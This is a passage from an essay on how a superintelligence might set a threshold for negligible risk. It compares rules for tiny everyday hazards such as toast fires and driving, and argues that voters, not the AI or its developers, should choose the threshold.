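He also argues that a small intervention can take away a great deal of control. Suppose an AI wants someone to make at least $1,000,000 and predicts that she will earn $999,750 by herself, so it gives her $250. On one view, she made 99.975 percent of the money, but on another, her work made no difference, because the AI would have given her the whole million if she had done nothing. The second view implies that the AI would help her more but control her less if it gave her $1,000,000 and let her add her own $999,750.

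The same could happen with safety. If a superintelligence always adjusted kitchens until each had the same fire risk, a careful cook's neighbours would be no safer than a careless cook's. But Yudkowsky concedes that if he were trying to cure cancer, he would not care whether he or the AI cured it. Most people presumably feel the same about not killing their neighbours. So his argument is a better reason for letting people visit a friend or keep a dog than for leaving them to prevent their own toaster fires.

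### Six rules for one city

The table applies six possible rules to the city of a million people and its one-in-a-billion acts. We chose the levels so that most of the rules would exempt these acts.

| Rule | Level | Effect on the city's ordinary acts | Most deaths a year the rule would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability limit per act | 1 in a million | Permits them all | 3,650 at ten acts a day each, or more if one act can kill several people |
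| Expected-harm limit per act | A millionth of a death | Permits them all | 3,650 at ten acts a day each |
| Yearly allowance for risk imposed | 5 in a million per person | Permits them all | 5 |
| Ceiling on the total risk a person bears | 5 in a million a year | Permits them all | 5 |
| Benefit test | Benefit at least ten times the expected harm | Permits any act worth at least 6 cents | No fixed number |
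| Normic threshold | A death must have an abnormality of at least 2 | Permits toast but perhaps not exhaust fumes | No fixed number |

A *probability limit per act* is the easiest rule to explain, but also the easiest to evade. We estimate that a 200-mile journey by an American driver has about a 1.1 in a million chance of killing somebody else, which exceeds a limit of one in a million. If the driver stops for lunch halfway and counts the journey as two, each is within the limit. Adler observes that this limit might not even prevent paralysis, because his own driving carries at least that much risk. Whether his driving does depends on how much of it counts as a single act. People exposed to many small risks at once, such as the residents of a busy street, lose under this rule.

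An *expected-harm limit* also covers remote chances of a large accident, which the first rule ignores. The driver can still split her journey to stay under the limit. Anyone whose work carries a remote chance of a large accident loses some freedom, including people who run dams and chemical plants.

With a *yearly allowance*, stopping for lunch makes no difference, because both halves of the journey count towards the same total. People could still divide the risk among themselves. A company that had used up its allowance could hire contractors, and a parent could ask a child to make the toast. The superintelligence would have to count the risk against whoever arranged the act.

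A single allowance for everybody also fits real lives badly. An American driver would use up an allowance of 5 in a million after about 900 miles. If the city raised it to 60 in a million, typical drivers could cover 10,000 miles a year and still cook, but someone without a car could cook breakfast 16 times as dangerously as his neighbours do. A truck driver who covers 100,000 miles would still need more than nine people's allowances, even though his driving mostly benefits other people. Trading would solve his problem, as with the stove allowances in the valley, but poor people might then sell their allowances and have little freedom left to take risks.

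A *ceiling on the risk each person bears* protects potential victims directly. Nobody can evade it by splitting an act into parts or dividing it among several people, because all the parts count towards the same victim's total. A polluter can still evade it, up to a point, by spreading the risk over more victims. Everyone in the city already bears a risk of 3.65 in a million a year. A polluter who added one in a million for each resident would bring the total to 4.65, still under the ceiling, and would kill one person on average. The next polluter could not do the same, so the ceiling would favour whoever came first unless the city had a fairer way to share out the remaining allowance.

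Neighbours of vulnerable people would also be worse off. A woman who lives beside a frail man in a wooden house might have to give up her toaster, while a household across the street kept an identical one. The man could also suffer if landlords learned that nobody wanted to live next to him.

The *benefit test* is the hardest rule to evade by splitting an activity into smaller ones. Adler's factory uses a dirtier process that saves $70 million a year and kills ten people. It fails the test because the savings are only 1.17 times the cost of the deaths, and our version requires ten times. Suppose the owner divides the work among 200 plants in different places. Each plant saves $350,000 a year and causes a twentieth of an expected death, and the most exposed person near each faces a risk of 1 in 2 million instead of 1 in 10,000. A threshold of one in a million for individual risk would let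 all 200 plants use the dirty process, though together they would still kill ten people a year. The benefit test would not let any of them use it, because each plant's savings are still only 1.17 times the cost of the deaths it causes.

The owner might make a stronger case by counting all of the factory's output as a benefit of the dirty process. If that output is worth $1 billion a year, he could say that the benefits are nearly 17 times the cost of the deaths. The superintelligence would have to reply, as Adler does, by comparing the dirty process with the clean one, since the city could have the output either way.

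The test has other drawbacks. If the superintelligence measures benefits by what people would pay, it would forbid a poor man to make toast worth 5 cents to him but allow a richer man who would pay more. A roulette enthusiast who would pay a dollar to fire at a sleeper with one-in-a-billion odds would easily pass the test, although Smith holds that no amount of pleasure could justify the game. The main drawback is that the test does not set a floor, since the superintelligence would still have to find out what every breakfast was worth to the person eating it.

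A *normic threshold* forbids roulette at any odds, and nobody can evade it by splitting an act or spreading it over more people. But it doesn't protect the victims of freak fires, since it would permit any number of such fires. Smith considers raising the threshold so that more abnormal harms count too, but rejects this as a general strategy because each increase makes more everyday acts infringe somebody's rights, until the paralysis problem returns.

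Some of these rules would work better together. A superintelligence could use a ceiling to track the total risk to each person and a limit per act to tell people what they may do without asking. If someone's total approached the ceiling, it could look for changes to roads, buildings and products before restricting anybody's conduct. The city would also need a separate ban on games like roulette, which the limits on probability and expected harm permit if the chance of harm is small enough. People would lose almost nothing from that ban, whereas lowering the general floor far enough to cover a one-in-a-billion game would also cover making toast.

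### A minute a day

Suppose the superintelligence could prevent all 3.65 of the city's deaths if everyone spent six seconds on a safety check before each risky act. With ten such acts a day, each person would spend a minute a day on checks.

The city would spend 365 million minutes a year on the checks, or about 694 person-years. If each person saved would otherwise lose 40 years of life, the checks would save 146 life-years. The city would lose almost five times as much time as it gained. On this measure, the checks would be worthwhile only if they took each person less than about 13 seconds a day.

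The calculation counts a minute spent checking a toaster as a minute of life lost, which is too pessimistic. If the check is only a fifth as bad as losing the minute, the two sides are about equal. The result therefore depends on how much people dislike the checks, which a superintelligence could learn only by asking or observing them.

Some moral theories reject the comparison. An ex post contractualist would point out that nobody loses 694 years. Each resident loses about six hours a year to the checks, or 20 days over an eighty-year life, while each person who dies without them loses 40 years. No resident's complaint about the checks is nearly as strong as the complaint of someone who would die without them. On this view, complaints cannot be added together across people, so the city should require the checks.

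An ex ante contractualist also refuses to add up different people's losses, but can reach the opposite conclusion. Over eighty years, the checks would spare each resident a 1 in 3,400 chance of dying. If each death takes away 40 years of life, the checks save each resident about four days on average, but they take up 20 days. If a lost minute is as bad as the calculation assumes, every resident has better prospects without the checks, so nobody has a reason to demand them.

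This second argument works only if everyone faces the same risk. Suppose instead that all the deaths occur among 10,000 people who live in old wooden houses. Each of them loses an average of about five days of life expectancy every year, and would gladly give up six hours to avoid it. The checks would still take 694 person-years across the city and save 146, but the ex ante view now supports them. A superintelligence could do better than either policy by requiring checks only from the 50,000 people who live near the wooden houses. They would spend about 35 person-years to save 146.

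Refusing to add up different people's losses also has an awkward consequence when rules accumulate. The city might have 480 hazards, each of which kills a few people a year and would disappear if everyone gave up another minute a day. No resident's complaint about any one of these minutes would outweigh a death, but together they would take eight hours a day. An ex post contractualist can reply that the minutes one person loses count together, because they are all hers. She could reasonably object to losing eight hours a day. But the superintelligence would then have to assess each new rule along with all the earlier ones, and decide when another minute was too much to ask.

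### Making surroundings safer

Making a toaster safer is often cheaper than changing how people use it. A six-second check costs 5 cents of someone's time at $30 an hour and removes a risk worth 0.6 cents. Suppose a toaster that switches itself off when it detects smoke costs $5 more than an ordinary one, lasts ten years and halves the risk to the neighbours. Over 3,650 rounds of toast, it would remove about $11 of that risk without anyone having to do anything differently, at a cost of less than 0.14 cents a round.

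Such changes also interfere less with people's choices. In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky says that he usually considers modifying environments before modifying people. He points out that nobody prays to gravity to make an exception for their aeroplane, because everyone understands that gravity does not adapt to individuals. People learn how it works and use it. They can do the same with a toaster that always switches off at the same level of smoke, whereas a machine that judged each cook's character would invite pleading and attempts to deceive it.

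But making surroundings safer can restrict the people at risk instead of the people who endanger them. The fence in Smith's river case keeps people away from the poisoned water but does not restrict the polluter. Railings that stop pedestrians from crossing a busy road similarly restrict the pedestrians and not the drivers. A superintelligence that cared only about the number of deaths might prefer to fence in the pedestrians, since they would be easier to control than the traffic.

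The choice of measure matters here too, because a fence can make each injury more abnormal without making injuries rarer. A city that judged its safety programme by normic risk could improve its record by putting up warning signs that everyone ignored, because people would then ask why the victim had ignored them. The signs would not improve the city's record if it counted deaths instead.

Changing people's surroundings can also hide a decision they would have contested. Residents would notice a ban on driving to see friends, but they might not notice if the superintelligence redesigned the streets so that hardly anyone found the journey worthwhile. To remedy this, Yudkowsky proposes in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that such a world should have rules people can understand, predict and use.

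### What writers on AI have proposed

Yudkowsky's main proposal is that a superintelligence should follow humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. This is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together, to the extent that their wishes would agree. In his simplest example, a man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B.

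A cook who wants the superintelligence to leave her kitchen alone may be in Fred's position if she doesn't know that her toaster has a frayed wire. She would probably want to be told about the wire. This suggests that a floor should limit the superintelligence's orders more strictly than its warnings. But warnings should be limited too, because someone who received ten a day would soon ignore them.

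Yudkowsky thinks that preventing something should take less agreement than steering humanity towards a particular future. He would have a superintelligence be conservative about saying "yes" and "listen carefully for 'no.'" How this applies to small risks is unclear, because the people who would die might say no to toasters and everybody else might say no to inspections. The principle seems to favour freedom here, since preventing every one-in-a-billion risk would mean directing much of what a million people do each day. Yudkowsky soon came to doubt that the rule belonged in the initial design.

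His sketch of a good future is closer to a floor. He suggests that humanity's extrapolated volition should choose a small set of background rules, all of which people could learn in a reasonable time, and not optimize every detail of people's lives. These rules would be something like laws of nature, and his current example is that people age and die. In such a world, there might be no law against making toast near a curtain, but fires might never spread from one home to another. His essay *What I Think, If Not Why* describes a superintelligence that sets up better rules and then fades into the background, "silent as the laws of Nature once were".

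In both works, he refuses to build this picture into the machine. He calls such rules guesses and warns that a rule built in at the start may be harder to remove than it would have been to add later. On his approach, humanity's extrapolated volition would set the floor, rather than programmers deciding it beforehand.

A comment under *Free to Optimize* argues that the rules people would want concern complicated things such as persons and harm, so it may take a mind to apply them, and people would then be living under an alien mind. A reply points out that judges also reason in complicated ways, but people can predict them because people reason in similar ways. This is reassuring only if the superintelligence judges harm in a similar way to humans. A limit defined by wiring and smoke would be easier to predict than a general instruction to prevent harm.

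In a series of posts begun in 2022, the AI researcher Andrew Critch proposed that AI safety should pay more attention to *boundaries*, such as a cell's membrane, a person's skin or a country's border. A rule against crossing other people's boundaries without consent fits the idea of preventing harm to others, and it rules out roulette more naturally than a probability threshold does. But smoke, germs and exhaust fumes cross people's skin and enter their lungs all the time. Anyone applying such a rule to small risks would have to say how much of a crossing matters, and so would still need a floor.

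Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about what would give people's lives meaning if technology had solved their practical problems. That question has more bearing on how much restrictions burden people than on the size of the floor. If machines did all the necessary work, people might care less about a minute a day and more about the freedom to do something difficult or slightly dangerous.

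*time to think about asi constitutions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers how to write a constitution for a superintelligence. It discusses extrapolated volition and the "long reflection", a proposed period in which humanity would work out its values before doing anything irreversible, as earlier attempts at the same problem. The essay leaves some basic terms for the drafters to define. A constitution that allowed a superintelligence to act only against "harm to others" would have to define those words carefully, because an unqualified definition would cover even the tiny risk that making toast poses to other people.

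### Who should choose the number

Better science can't settle where to set the floor, as earlier attempts to define a negligible risk showed. Adler's other example is the FDA's rules for food additives that do not cause cancer. The agency takes the largest dose that had no observed harmful effect on laboratory animals and typically divides it by 100 to protect consumers. He quotes the toxicologist Joseph Rodricks and colleagues, who call this factor "merely an accepted stopping point". Dividing by 200 or 1,000 would give more assurance, and only an infinite factor would give complete assurance, so someone had to choose where to stop.

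A superintelligence would be well placed to advise a city on where to set the floor, because it could predict the results of several possible floors. Adler imagines a similar adviser for an ordinary official. The adviser has unlimited reasoning ability and does all the calculations, but may tell her only whether to use the full calculation or a shortcut.

But it should not have the final say. Every reduction in the floor would give it power over acts it previously had to leave alone. Even if it had no desire for power, it would need to know how much a death matters compared with a lost minute and how much people value being left alone, and the city's residents disagree about both.

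The developers of the superintelligence have no better claim to set the floor. Yudkowsky writes that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". He also thinks designers should assume that their moral principles may be wrong and provide a way to correct them. A company that set the floor at one in a million because regulators often use that number would repeat what American agencies did when they adopted the FDA's figure.

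A vote among the people who live under the floor would be fairer, and the superintelligence could make the vote better informed. If each death counts as 40 lost years, saving one life a year in the city is equivalent to saving each resident about three and a half seconds a day. The superintelligence could tell voters that one floor would save two lives a year but take ten seconds a day from each resident, and that another would save no lives and take no time. Voters who cared only about total time would reject the first floor, since two lives are equivalent to only seven seconds a day per resident. Others might accept it because they think a death is worse than any number of lost seconds.

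But a majority might neglect the people in the wooden houses, who are only 1 percent of the city, because everyone else would save time by leaving them in danger. To protect them, the city could set a ceiling on the risk anyone may bear. This ceiling would be a basic right that a simple majority could not change, and voters would choose the floor for single acts within it. The city could not leave the whole decision to each neighbourhood, because fumes and traffic cross neighbourhood boundaries and many small local totals can add up to a large one, as in the thousand towns.

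Yudkowsky thinks his method might let a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity counter a weak, confused one held by 60 percent. This could protect the people in the wooden houses, but it could also protect a minority passionately attached to fireworks. The superintelligence would also judge what people would want if they knew more. Yudkowsky says that a person helping a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at such predictions and too inclined to meddle. He does not apply this limit to a superintelligence, but a city that could not check the superintelligence's reasoning would have good reason to do so, and to treat its estimate of what residents would want if they knew more as advice to the voters.

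Whoever sets the floor should be able to change it, because population, technology and the value people place on their time will change, and some early estimates of risk will turn out to be wrong. But if the floor could change at any moment, people would lose the predictability that justified having one. The city could review it every few years, announce changes well in advance, and allow the superintelligence to act sooner only if deaths rose far above what voters had been told to expect.
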